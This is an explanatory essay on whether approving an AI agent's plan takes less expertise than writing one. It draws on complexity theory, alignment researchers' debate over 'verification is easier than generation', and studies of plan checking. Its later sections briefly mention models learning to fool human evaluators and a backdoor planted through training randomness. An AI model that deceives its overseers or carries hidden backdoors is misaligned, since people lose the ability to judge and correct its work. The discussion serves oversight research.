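# Is judging a task decomposition easier than producing one?

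## Why it matters whether judging a plan is easier than writing one

A task decomposition breaks a goal into subtasks and specifies their order and the dependencies between them. It is a plan when someone means to carry it out. People have long used plans to hand work to other people, and they now also use them to hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with some freedom over how. The person or organisation an agent works for is the principal. Economists use the same terms in the principal–agent problem, where the agent has motives of its own and may work against the principal's intent. But even an agent that works faithfully for its principal can propose a bad plan.

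Either the principal or the agent can write the plan. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes fine-grained requests from coarse-grained ones, which may leave the agent to break the objective down further. A principal who makes a fine-grained request has to know the parts of the job in advance. With a coarse-grained request, the principal can wait for the agent to propose the parts and then approve or reject them. Whether the principal then needs to know less, or only has less to write, depends on how hard it is to tell a sound plan from an unsound one.

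### The specification burden

The specification burden is the time and knowledge a principal needs to say what should be done, including breaking down the goal. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to specify a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. For the colleague, they mostly stated the overall intent and left out what an expert would know or could discover. They trusted the colleague with a short brief because hiring had already tested the colleague's expertise. For the AI, they wrote step-by-step instructions with evaluation criteria, mandatory check-ins and selected background material, because they believed that current AI has little ability to infer intent or set priorities. The participants never ran their specifications, so the study shows what people think an agent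 needs, which may be more than it actually needs.

In software, a loose prompt gets an agent started at once, but somebody still has to decide, over rounds of review, whether the result matches the real goal, according to an article published by O'Reilly. Approving a plan moves part of that decision ahead of the work. The timing matters most when a step cannot be undone, as in Tomašev and colleagues' example of deleting a database.

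### The argument for approving instead of writing

The case for letting the agent write the plan has four steps.

1. Writing a sound decomposition of a large goal takes domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the field in which the task lies.
2. An agent can propose a decomposition.
3. Judging a proposed decomposition takes less domain expertise than writing one.
4. Therefore a principal can delegate large goals without the expertise to break them down.

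Few people would dispute that planning takes expertise, and products already on the market show that agents can propose plans, though not always sound ones. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,109 tasks that called for a complete plan before any action. The benchmark counted a plan as correct only if it was logically sound, was executable and fully met the objectives. GPT-5 did best, with 74.5 per cent of its plans correct, and GPT-4o reached 19.5 per cent. A language model graded the plans against reference solutions, and newer models may well score higher. But as long as some plans are bad and the principal cannot know in advance which, somebody has to judge them. Delegating planning to an agent therefore reduces the expertise the principal needs only if judging a plan takes less expertise than writing one.

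Even if judging a plan takes less knowledge than writing one, a principal may still know too little to judge it. The argument concerns principals who know too little to write a sound plan, and it works only for those who know enough to judge one. For example, a junior engineer might be able to judge a plan that only a senior engineer could write, but that doesn't help a shopkeeper who knows no engineering. The argument is weaker still if judging takes different knowledge from writing, and not just less of it. Search problems in computer science give a general reason to expect judging to take less knowledge, but how far that reason applies to plans is open to dispute.

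### What coding agents put up for approval

Plan approval is now a standard feature of coding agents. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan. The software blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions that have the option of bypassing permission checks. The user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but confirm each edit, or send it back with comments. The user can also edit the plan directly in a text editor.

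Other products follow a similar sequence. *Plan Mode*, a documentation page for the code editor Cursor, lists clarifying questions, research in the codebase, a plan that the user reviews and edits, and a click to start building. Salesforce's agent presents plans with sections for context, goals, non-goals and approach, followed by numbered tasks. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a read-only mode in which the agent asks about the user's goals before it proposes a strategy. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning for ambiguous architecture, unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and advises users to skip it for renames and obvious bug fixes. Cursor gives similar advice, and adds that the hard part is often working out what change to make. Unclear requirements are a natural reason to ask for a plan, but they also give the user less to check the plan against.

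Some developers save these plans alongside their code, which makes it possible to see what the plans contain. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 software repositories on GitHub in May 2026 and found 85 plan files in ten of them. The files averaged 876 words, and the longest ran to 5,227. The researchers sorted their main sections by content:

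| Content of the section | Plan files with such a section (of 85) |
|---|---|
| Implementation steps | 54 |
| Files and locations | 46 |
| Testing and validation | 40 |
| Project context | 29 |
| Architecture and design | 26 |
| Design constraints and decisions | 21 |
| Tooling and build configuration | 20 |
| Analysis and findings | 18 |
| Task breakdown | 13 |

One repository supplied 66 of the 85 files, and a single developer committed 64 of those, so the proportions reflect the habits of very few people. The plans' general contents are still informative. A typical plan specifies what the agent should do and where, and a little under half the files have a section on how to check the result. Only a quarter have a section on constraints and decisions, where a reader would look for what the work must not disturb. Abubakar and colleagues found no plan whose main purpose was to clarify requirements.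 Only seven files changed after the first commit, but this is weak evidence about how carefully anyone read them, because a user may revise a plan before saving it.

### An invented example: the clinic's booking service

The following case is invented. The owner of a small clinic asks an agent to move the clinic's appointments from its old online booking service to a new one. The agent proposes this plan:

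1. Export the bookings from the old service.
2. Match the exported fields to those of the new service.
3. Import the bookings.
4. Cancel the old service.
5. Test the new service.
6. Train the staff.

Each line names something that a competent person would do in such a move. The plan nevertheless has four flaws.

- The early cancellation is a flaw of order. The clinic gives up the old service before anyone has tested the new one, and if the test fails it has no booking service at all.
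- The lost bookings are an omission, meaning a necessary subtask that the plan leaves out. Patients go on booking through the old service after the export, and no step carries those bookings over.
- The double reminders are an interaction flaw, a fault in how subtasks affect one another when each looks right alone. Between the import and the cancellation both services hold the same appointments, and both send reminders. A patient who has moved an appointment in one service still gets a reminder of the old time from the other.
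- The deleted records are a flaw of aim. Cancelling the old service erases past records that the owner must keep. The agent has planned the move it was asked for, at the cost of something else the principal needs.

An owner who spots and corrects one flaw in the plan can make two others worse. The obvious way to fix the early cancellation is to test first and cancel afterwards, but both services then run together for longer. Patients therefore receive more double reminders and have more time to make bookings that nobody will transfer.

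Sun and colleagues sort the errors in agents' plans into six types: misunderstood goals, missing subtasks, violated constraints, faulty logic (which includes wrong order and missing prerequisites), misused tools and invented facts. In the clinic's plan, the early cancellation is faulty logic, and the lost bookings come from a missing subtask. Deleting the records violates a constraint if the owner stated it, but if the owner never mentioned the records, comparing the plan with the request won't reveal the fault. The double reminders don't fit any type exactly but are closest to faulty logic. The plan has no misused tools or invented facts, which are usually faults within a single step, such as a call to an export function that the old service doesn't offer.

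This limits what a line-by-line check can achieve. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegator keep splitting a task until somebody can verify the outcome of each part. The clinic could verify that the export file is complete, the fields match and the import succeeded, and still lose every booking made after the export.

### Three meanings of "easier"

"Judging is easier than writing" can mean that judging takes less time, requires less knowledge, or leads to fewer mistakes. The clinic owner saves time by reading six lines in a minute, since writing them might take an evening with the help pages of two booking services. An IT consultant who approves a plan in a minute, when writing it would have taken an hour, saves 59 minutes but may have drawn on years of experience to do it. A principal can manage without the expertise only if judging requires less knowledge than writing, and measuring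 the time saved doesn't show whether it does.

Savings of either kind mean little without an error rate, because anyone can approve a plan instantly without reading it. A judge can make a mistake by rejecting a sound plan or approving an unsound one. Approving an AI's unsound plan is a case of overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Experiments on plan approval can measure how often people do this.

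Researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for the difference between how well a judge produces answers to one kind of task and how well the same judge assesses them. A judge can have a wide gap and still judge poorly. Suppose the clinic owner would write a sound plan one time in ten and recognise a bad plan six times in ten. The owner is much better at judging plans than at writing them, but would still approve four of every ten bad plans.

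### Four acts that pass for judging

"Judging" a plan can mean finding a flaw in it, certifying that it has none, checking it against one's own aims, or choosing the better of two plans. A principal who approves a plan accepts it as a whole, so they need to certify that it has no flaws and check that it fits their aims. A person who can find single flaws or pick the better of two plans may still be unable to certify a plan or check it against their aims.

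The owner needs to find only one flaw to send the clinic's plan back, and can expose the early cancellation by asking what happens if the test fails. But to certify the plan, the owner has to rule out every flaw that matters. Suppose a judge has a 50 per cent chance of noticing each of the four flaws, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 per cent, while the chance of noticing all four is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent. Further rounds of review help with flaws the judge missed through haste, but do little for a flaw the judge lacks the knowledge to recognise, because the chance of noticing it stays near zero however often the judge reads the plan.

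Choosing the better of two plans is less demanding than judging whether a plan is good, since the better one may still be bad. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegator may need to generate several decompositions and estimate the success rate, cost and duration of each. Comparing these estimates can show that one plan is cheaper or more likely to succeed. It will not reveal the lost bookings if every plan omits the same step, which may well happen when one agent produces them all.

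The owner, who knows what the clinic needs better than any engineer does, seems best placed to check a plan against the clinic's aims, but may still miss the deleted records. Noticing them requires knowing both that the clinic must keep them and that cancelling the service erases them. The owner may know only the first fact, and an engineer only the second. The agent could bring the two facts together by asking a clarifying question, but only if it recognises that it lacks information. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing necessary information from tasks, so that the right response was to decline. GPT-5 declined 40 per cent of these tasks.

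## The general argument from search, and the case against it

People who expect judging to be easier than producing usually argue that producing requires search. Whoever produces an answer must find it among many candidates, most of them wrong, while a judge only has to decide whether one candidate is good enough.

### Searching and checking

A sudoku puzzle with 30 printed digits has 51 empty cells. Each could hold any of nine digits, so there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill the grid, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸, and only one is right. A good solver rules out most of them quickly but still has to try possibilities and backtrack. A child who could never solve the puzzle can check a solution by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 and that the grid matches the printed digits.

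Factoring is a more extreme case. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second because it only requires multiplying them. Cook argues that generative AI's unreliability matters less where checking an answer is far easier than producing one.

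People who can't recall a former colleague's name will often pick it out of a staff list at once. One long-standing account in psychology treats recall as a search in which the mind brings up candidates and then recognises the right one, so a person who is shown the name skips the first stage. In the same way, a clinic owner who would have forgotten to train the staff can see that step in a plan and agree that it belongs there.

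But recognition only works on what a person has already learned. The staff list doesn't help someone who never knew the colleague. Likewise, a plan can remind an expert of something she knows but didn't think of, but that is no reason to think someone without the knowledge can judge the plan. A plan also prompts the reader only about the steps it contains, so noticing a missing step is closer to recall.

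### NP in plain words

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, makes the contrast between searching and checking precise. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for "fast". The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure V such that, for every input x:

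the answer for x is "yes" ⇔ there is some y for which V(x, y) accepts,

where the length of y is at most polynomial in the length of x. In sudoku, on grids of any size, x is the puzzle, y is a completed grid and V is the check of rows, columns and boxes.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve a problem quickly can ignore the evidence. If every problem in NP were also in P, every answer that is quick to check would also be quick to find. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no method can quickly find answers to those problems, even though the answers can be checked quickly.

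One feature of the definition that matters for plans is that V is given as part of the problem. For example, someone checking a sudoku doesn't have to work out what makes a solution correct.

The definition also guarantees evidence only for "yes" answers. For example, someone can show that two networks have the same pattern of connections under different labels by listing which node corresponds to which, and a checker can then compare the connections. But nobody knows a polynomial-time method for establishing that two networks don't match. Similarly, someone who finds a flaw in a plan can point to it, but there may be no short evidence that a plan has no flaws.

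### The claim outside mathematics

Several AI researchers have extended the principle well beyond formal problems. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, used it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) to argue that alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, could progress much faster if AI systems did much of the research and people evaluated it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has sometimes summarised his view as "verification is easier than generation", according to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024). John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, rejects the principle.

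Leike starts from the belief that P and NP differ, then gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. One could add that a user can tell that a program is useful without being able to write it, and that an auditor may catch a fraud with far less effort than the fraudster put in.

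Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to produce and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. Chance could account for much of this agreement, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions are correct, because the committees could be making the same mistakes.

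The peer review example is also weak support for delegating to non-experts because the reviewers write papers of this kind themselves, so it only shows that judging saves experts time. The sports example does show people judging without the skill to perform, but the rules define what counts as winning and a scoreboard displays it.

Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but deciding whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Food supplements are often bad because buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in them. He also leaves open whether evaluating code is easier than writing it when the evaluator isn't allowed to run it. He allows that rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. A principal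 who approves a plan is in a similar position, since nobody has carried the plan out yet.

Leike later joined Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) he makes a narrower argument. He argues that people can supervise an automated alignment researcher of human ability because alignment research is their own field, so they will be able to read and understand its work. He also reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, where it is difficult to say what a good answer is. Because this newer argument is about experts judging work in their own field, it gives no reason to think that a shopkeeper could judge an engineering plan.

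### When checking is easy: Wei's five conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei treats the gap as varying from task to task. A Sudoku puzzle is much easier to check than to solve. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or writing data-processing code that someone else must follow to see whether it works. Some take longer to check, as an essay can when its facts need checking. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

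Wei gives a website like Instagram as one example of easy checking. A team of engineers takes years to build it, but any layperson can quickly see that it works. However, a layperson can check only what a visitor can see, such as whether a posted photograph appears, and not whether the site stores passwords safely. The check also requires a finished website, which someone judging a plan doesn't have.

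Wei also points out that work done in advance can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition math problem, and with a good set of tests, a programmer can check code without reading it. But someone who knows the subject has to write the key or the tests. The checker needs less expertise only because that person has already put the criterion for a sound answer into a form that is easy to apply.

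Wei is mainly interested in training AI. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he names five properties that make a task verifiable. Here is how they apply to the invented plan for moving a clinic's bookings.

| Condition | What it requires | The clinic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | The owner and an engineer may disagree about how long to pay for both services |
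| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | Reading takes a minute, but it may take weeks to learn whether the move worked |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can be checked at once | One owner reads one plan at a time |
| Low noise | The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution | A plan may read well and still lose bookings |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | It is unclear whether losing bookings is worse than sending double reminders |

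Scalability and ranking matter most in training, where a program has to score huge numbers of attempts. A principal with a single plan to judge doesn't need them. Objective truth and low noise matter in both settings, and the clinic's plan is weak on those two criteria.

### A problem that is easier to solve than to check

Critics of the argument from NP, including Wentworth, object that it is nearly circular. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the theory supports only the claim that checking is easier than finding for those problems. This is much weaker than the claim that checking is easier in general.

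Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a program can just print "hello" and end, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. If some program H could do this, a programmer could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of H's answer, running forever if the answer is that D halts and halting if the answer is that it doesn't. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

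Individual programs can also be hard to judge. For example, a program of only a few lines can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To say whether it halts, a judge would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

In factoring, too, producing an answer can be easier than checking it. It is easy to choose two large primes and multiply them, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm from the result alone that it is the product of exactly two large primes. If the writer also gives the primes, the check is easy. How hard an answer is to judge therefore depends on what the writer supplies with it.

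### The pile of sand

The halting example compares two unequal tasks, because the writer may produce any program that halts, including the simplest, while the judge must be able to judge any program that anyone might submit. Defenders of the principle answer with the example of a pile of sand that must be more than six inches tall. A worker can satisfy the request by making a pile twelve inches tall. If the worker instead makes one of 6.0000001 inches, a judge needs a very precise instrument, and perhaps a more exact definition of "tall", to say whether it passes. But the judge can ask for a taller pile instead of deciding.

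The same policy works for programs. A judge could accept only programs without loops or recursion (functions that call themselves), since such programs always halt. This judge would reject many programs that halt, but would never accept one that doesn't. A less strict judge could also accept programs that come with a proof of halting, and reject any proof too long to follow. In practical delegation a judge can usually refuse a borderline case, so Turing's result isn't a serious obstacle to approving plans.

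Under this policy, though, a judge will refuse some sound plans because they are unclear, and some goals may have no sound plan that is also clear. The policy also relies on the judge noticing that a case is borderline. The program about even numbers is obviously hard to judge, but an unsound plan may look perfectly clear.

### Flaws that the judge does not know to look for

Flaws are most dangerous when someone is trying to hide them, because an attacker can put all their effort into concealing one fault while the judge has to search everywhere. Peer review seems easier than writing papers partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If a single missed error had terrible consequences, few people would consider themselves competent to review. Leike makes a similar concession for inputs an adversary has constructed. For example, a programmer can plant a hidden backdoor in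 an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, so an evaluator who doesn't know this is possible will miss an important flaw in the training code.

Defenders reply that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. A reviewer who would never have found a security hole can often understand it when shown, so a principal could ask other AI systems to look for problems. This helps a judge reject bad plans more than certify good ones, because the critics may have missed some flaws.

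Most agents that propose plans aren't trying to trick anyone. But developers train many models on human ratings, which reward answers people approve of, including some that only look good. A flaw can therefore be as hard to see as if someone had hidden it on purpose. Leike himself expects models to eventually learn to fool their human evaluators.

People can miss flaws even when no adversary or AI is involved. Wentworth gives the example of objects in his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth thinks buyers miss these flaws because they don't know what to look for, and he expects people who delegate research to AI to have the same problem.

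One example in the discussion below Wentworth's post is a buyer who outsources part of an app, receives a large piece of code, and wants to know whether it does what they want and whether it has security holes. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets a specification, could answer this in principle. But writing the specification can take as much work as writing the code, and buyers often don't understand what they want well enough to state it formally. Choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's long-term values is even harder to formalise. The appeal to NP fails here because nobody has written down the checking procedure V, rather than because the computation is hard.

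These examples don't refute the claim that judging is easier than producing. Someone who can't see what is wrong with a chair still finds it easier to try the chair than to build one, and is usually better off buying it, even though they may miss many of its faults.

### What a reliable judge must already know

A judge that accepts every sound plan and rejects every unsound one also knows enough to write a sound plan. It can go through the possible lists of steps systematically, testing each one until one passes. If a sound plan exists, this procedure will eventually find it.

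A person who can reliably judge every plan therefore knows enough to produce a sound one, given unlimited time. If they can't write one in practice, they have the criterion for a sound plan but lack time or the knowledge of where to look. An expert planner has both the criterion and that knowledge. A principal who delegates the writing to an agent doesn't have to search or know how to shorten the search, but still needs the criterion.

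How much this saves depends on how hard the search is. Suppose the clinic owner has a list of 50 possible steps and knows that a sound plan consists of six of them in some order. There are 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45 candidates, or about 11.4 billion. Testing them all at a minute each, without a break, would take the owner nearly 22,000 years, so being able to write a plan this way in principle has very little practical value. An engineer who writes a sound plan in an evening has expertise that a judge doesn't need. The saving can be very large, as with factoring large enough numbers, where anyone who can multiply can check an answer but nobody can carry out the search.

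Delegation can still reduce the expertise a person needs. A hospital roster for 200 nurses may be very hard to construct, although its rules on rest, qualifications and holidays fit on a page. If the rules are complete, a ward manager who is not good at making rosters can check a proposed one against them line by line.

The clinic's plan is different because the missing steps are easy to think of once someone knows what can go wrong. An owner who realises that patients keep booking after the export will soon think of transferring the later bookings too, or of closing the old service first. In a case like this, the engineer's advantage is mostly knowing what can go wrong, and the owner needs that knowledge to judge the plan as well.

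A judge who can explain a rejection is also closer to being able to write a plan than one who can only say yes or no. Suppose the owner could tell, for each of the six positions in the plan, whether the step in it was right. Trying all 50 steps in every position would take at most 300 judgements, or five hours at a minute each. This shortcut works only if each step can be judged independently of the others, so it fails for interaction flaws.

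### When the judge makes mistakes

Real judges aren't perfectly reliable, and testing drafts until one passes works much less well for them. Let p be the share of drafts that are sound and b the share of unsound drafts that the judge approves, and suppose for simplicity that the judge approves every sound draft. The share of approved plans that are sound is then

p / (p + (1 − p) b).

Suppose, as before, that the clinic owner has p = 0.1 and b = 0.4. If the owner writes drafts and keeps the first that passes, that draft will be sound about 22 per cent of the time, which is better than 10 per cent but still poor. For the figure to reach 90 per cent, the owner would have to catch almost 99 of every 100 bad plans (b of about 0.012).

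Better drafts help far more. If an agent's plans for the clinic were sound 74.5 per cent of the time, GPT-5's rate in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, about 88 per cent of the plans the same owner approved would be sound. Most of that comes from the agent, since approving every plan unread would already give 74.5 per cent. A principal who judges plans badly may therefore still do well to accept an agent's plan, because the agent plans better than they do. This supports trusting the agent, but it doesn't show that the principal can tell good plans from bad.

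The formula treats b as fixed, but b is close to 1 for a plan whose only flaw is one the owner doesn't know enough to recognise. If the owner reviews many drafts and rejects those with flaws they understand, they may eventually reach such a plan and approve it.

### Writing one plan against judging any plan

In one respect, judging a decomposition can require more knowledge than writing one. A writer needs one sound plan and can build it from methods they understand, while a judge has to assess whatever method the agent chose.

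The clinic owner might, for example, write a plan that moves no bookings. The new service handles appointments dated 1 March or later, and the old one keeps all earlier ones. Each appointment exists in only one service, so nothing is lost between them and no patient gets two sets of reminders. The owner keeps the old account open until someone has saved the records. The owner pays double fees for a few weeks, and moving an appointment from February to March is less convenient for patients. But the owner can see why this plan works without knowing anything about exports, matching fields or imports, while judging the agent's six-step plan requires some understanding of all three.

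Knowing how to write one sound plan also doesn't make the owner able to judge another. When a task has a single correct answer, anyone who can produce it can judge a proposal by doing the task and comparing the results. A person would check the sum of two 900-digit numbers this way. Plans rarely have a single correct version, so a difference between the agent's plan and the owner's may be a mistake or just another good method.

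The reply about the pile of sand applies here too. A judge who may reject any unfamiliar plan has some of the writer's freedom to stay with familiar methods. The owner could tell the agent, "I can't follow this, give me something simpler", and the agent might come back with the plan that moves no bookings. The owner would then have a plan they can judge without having to think of it themselves. This may be the most promising way for principals with little expertise to use plan approval, and its only drawbacks are another round of waiting and perhaps a less efficient plan.

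It works only if the owner realises that they don't fully understand the first plan. Most people would think they understood "Export the bookings" and "Import the bookings", because the words are plain. Neither step suggests that patients might book in between, so an owner who doesn't already know to ask about that has no obvious reason to send the plan back.

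## Checking the steps one by one

A judge needs almost no domain expertise to check a plan if somebody has written down what every step requires and what it changes. The judge only has to go through the steps in order and compare each with the list. Computer scientists who study automated planning have shown that, for problems in this form, checking a plan can take vastly less computation than finding one, but that the advantage shrinks when the judge wants to know more than whether the plan works.

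### A plan check by hand

A formal planning problem consists of facts that can be true or false, a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is sound if each action's preconditions are true just before it and the goal is true at the end. Researchers call this format STRIPS, after a planning system from 1971.

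The clinic's move to a new booking service, cut down to four actions, looks like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Old account open | Export file exists | – |
| Import | Export file exists | New service holds bookings | – |
| Test | New service holds bookings | Test passed | – |
| Cancel | Old account open, test passed | Old account closed | Old account open |

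At the start, the only true fact is that the old account is open. The goal is that the new service holds the bookings, the test is passed and the old account is closed. Suppose an agent proposes to export, import, test and cancel, in that order. The check goes as follows:

1. Exporting requires an open old account, and the account is open. The export file now exists.
2. Importing requires the export file, which exists. The new service now holds the bookings.
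3. Testing requires the new service to hold the bookings, and it does. The test is now passed.
4. Cancelling requires an open old account and a passed test, and both facts are true. The old account is now closed.

All three facts in the goal are true, so the plan is sound. The check takes eight lookups, five for preconditions and three for the goal. Checking a plan of n actions with at most k preconditions each takes at most nk lookups plus those for the goal, so a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check.

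The same procedure catches the early cancellation in the agent's original plan. If the clinic exports, imports and then cancels, the third action fails because the test has not yet been passed. A clerk who had never heard of online booking could find this flaw, and so could a program such as VAL, a widely used plan checker. *ProtoReasoning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used VAL to mark plans when preparing training problems for a language model. It accepted any plan that passed, so it needed no reference answer.

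### The cost of finding a plan

There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to fill four places with the clinic's four actions, and only one of them reaches the goal. A person would still find it quickly by working backwards, since cancelling requires a test, testing requires an import and importing requires an export. For a problem this small, finding a plan takes little more work than checking one.

Problems become much harder when actions can undo each other's effects, because a step towards one part of the goal can destroy another part. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the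 class. PSPACE includes NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that it also includes harder problems.

Planning can fall outside NP because a plan may be too long to check quickly. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 30 discs take more than a billion. Each move is easy to check, but checking them all at one move a second would take 34 years.

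Planning is hard even when the actions are simple. In Bylander's *Complexity Results for Planning* (1991), the problem remains PSPACE-complete when every action has only two preconditions and two effects. It drops to NP-complete if no action makes a fact false, because every useful action then adds at least one new fact, so a plan never needs more actions than there are facts.

These results show how large the advantage of checking can be in the worst cases. Planning programs solve many practical problems easily, so a principal with an ordinary office project may gain far less.

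### Harder questions about the same plan

A principal may also want to know whether a shorter plan would do. Anyone who has one can prove it by showing it. If none exists, the judge has to rule out every shorter sequence, and no known method always does this quickly. The clinic's problem has 84 sequences of one to three actions, and none reaches the goal. With 50 available actions and a plan of ten steps, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ shorter sequences. He and colleagues faced this difficulty when they set tasks that required the lowest-cost plan. Passing VAL was no longer enough, so they had to solve each problem with a planning program to find the lowest possible cost before they could mark the answer.

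Checking the agent's plan for the clinic would never reveal the simpler plan that moves no bookings. That is acceptable if the owner only needs a plan that works. It matters more when the job is expensive and a different plan might halve the cost.

The lookups also require the judge to know the starting state. The clinic owner may not know whether the export includes cancelled appointments or whether both services use the same time zone. In the simplest cases the judge can mark such facts as unknown and reject any plan with a precondition that depends on them. This isn't enough when an action's effects depend on an unknown fact, as when an import shifts every appointment by an hour if the time zones differ. A later step may correct the shift, so the judge has to follow each possibility through the plan. Three unknown facts give eight possible starting states, and 30 give more than a billion.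 The judge can reject the plan after finding one starting state from which it fails, but showing that it works from all of them can require an enormous number of checks, and nobody knows how to avoid this in every case.

A hierarchical task network, or HTN, is a formal planning problem with high-level tasks and rules that list the permitted ways to break each one down. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of leaving the house, which a person can do by the stairs or the elevator. Another difficulty is that these rules can express requirements that the goal leaves out. For example, a clinic might insist that two members of staff agree before anyone closes an account, so a sequence of steps can end with a closed account and still break the rule.

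*On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that checking whether a sequence of actions solves an HTN problem is NP-complete, even for very simple problems. It stays NP-complete even when the judge already knows that the sequence can be carried out. The sequence alone doesn't show which action belongs to which task. If a goal has 20 tasks and the rules permit three ways of doing each, about 3.5 billion combinations might have produced the sequence, and the judge has to search for one that did.

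If the planner supplies the breakdown along with the sequence of actions, the judge doesn't have to search for one. The judge compares each task with the rule the planner used and confirms that the actions match. An agent can therefore make a plan quicker to check by showing which task each step belongs to instead of giving a flat list. The check is also quick when every rule in the problem fixes a complete order for its parts.

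### Who writes the description

All these checks take the description of the domain as given. The plan that passed all eight lookups still loses late bookings, because no fact in the table represents them. The problems with double reminders and deleted records also remain.

A better description would expose these flaws, but a person who can write it already knows what is wrong with the plan. Someone could catch the lost bookings by adding the fact "old service closed to new bookings" and making it a precondition of exporting. The plan would then fail at its first action. They could catch the deleted records by adding the existence of past records to the starting state and the goal, and listing their loss as an effect of cancelling.

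The clerk caught even the early cancellation only because the table lists a passed test as a precondition of cancelling. The old service would probably let a customer cancel at any time. Whoever added the precondition had already recognised the danger of cancelling early, so the clerk didn't need to.

Like an answer key, a formal description moves the need for expertise from the judge to the person who writes it. This can still be worthwhile, because one description can serve many plans. A company that sells booking software could describe the switch to its product once, and every clinic that switched could check its plan against that description. But a principal with a one-off project would use the description only once, and writing it could take longer than writing the plan.

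In *More than a Name?*, Bercher, Höller et al. study HTN problems in which high-level tasks have their own preconditions and effects. The author of a description can use these preconditions and effects to test whether a breakdown "implements" the task's intended meaning. The test can catch a breakdown that contradicts what its author meant, but a person still has to supply that meaning. He et al. avoided most of this work by using standard domains from planning competitions, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages.

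### When models check their own proofs

Most plans come without a formal description, so judges have to rely on what they know. Researchers can compare judging with producing under these conditions by having the same language model do both on hundreds of tasks.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with mathematical proofs in *HARD2VERIFY*. They gave 80 recent olympiad problems to OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. After filtering, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking every step. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or built on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58 per cent of the steps were right, and only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

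Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. For each solution, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model got right (the solve rate) with the share on which its verdict matched the experts' (the verification rate). For all three models, the verification rate was higher on most problems. The researchers take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, and that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

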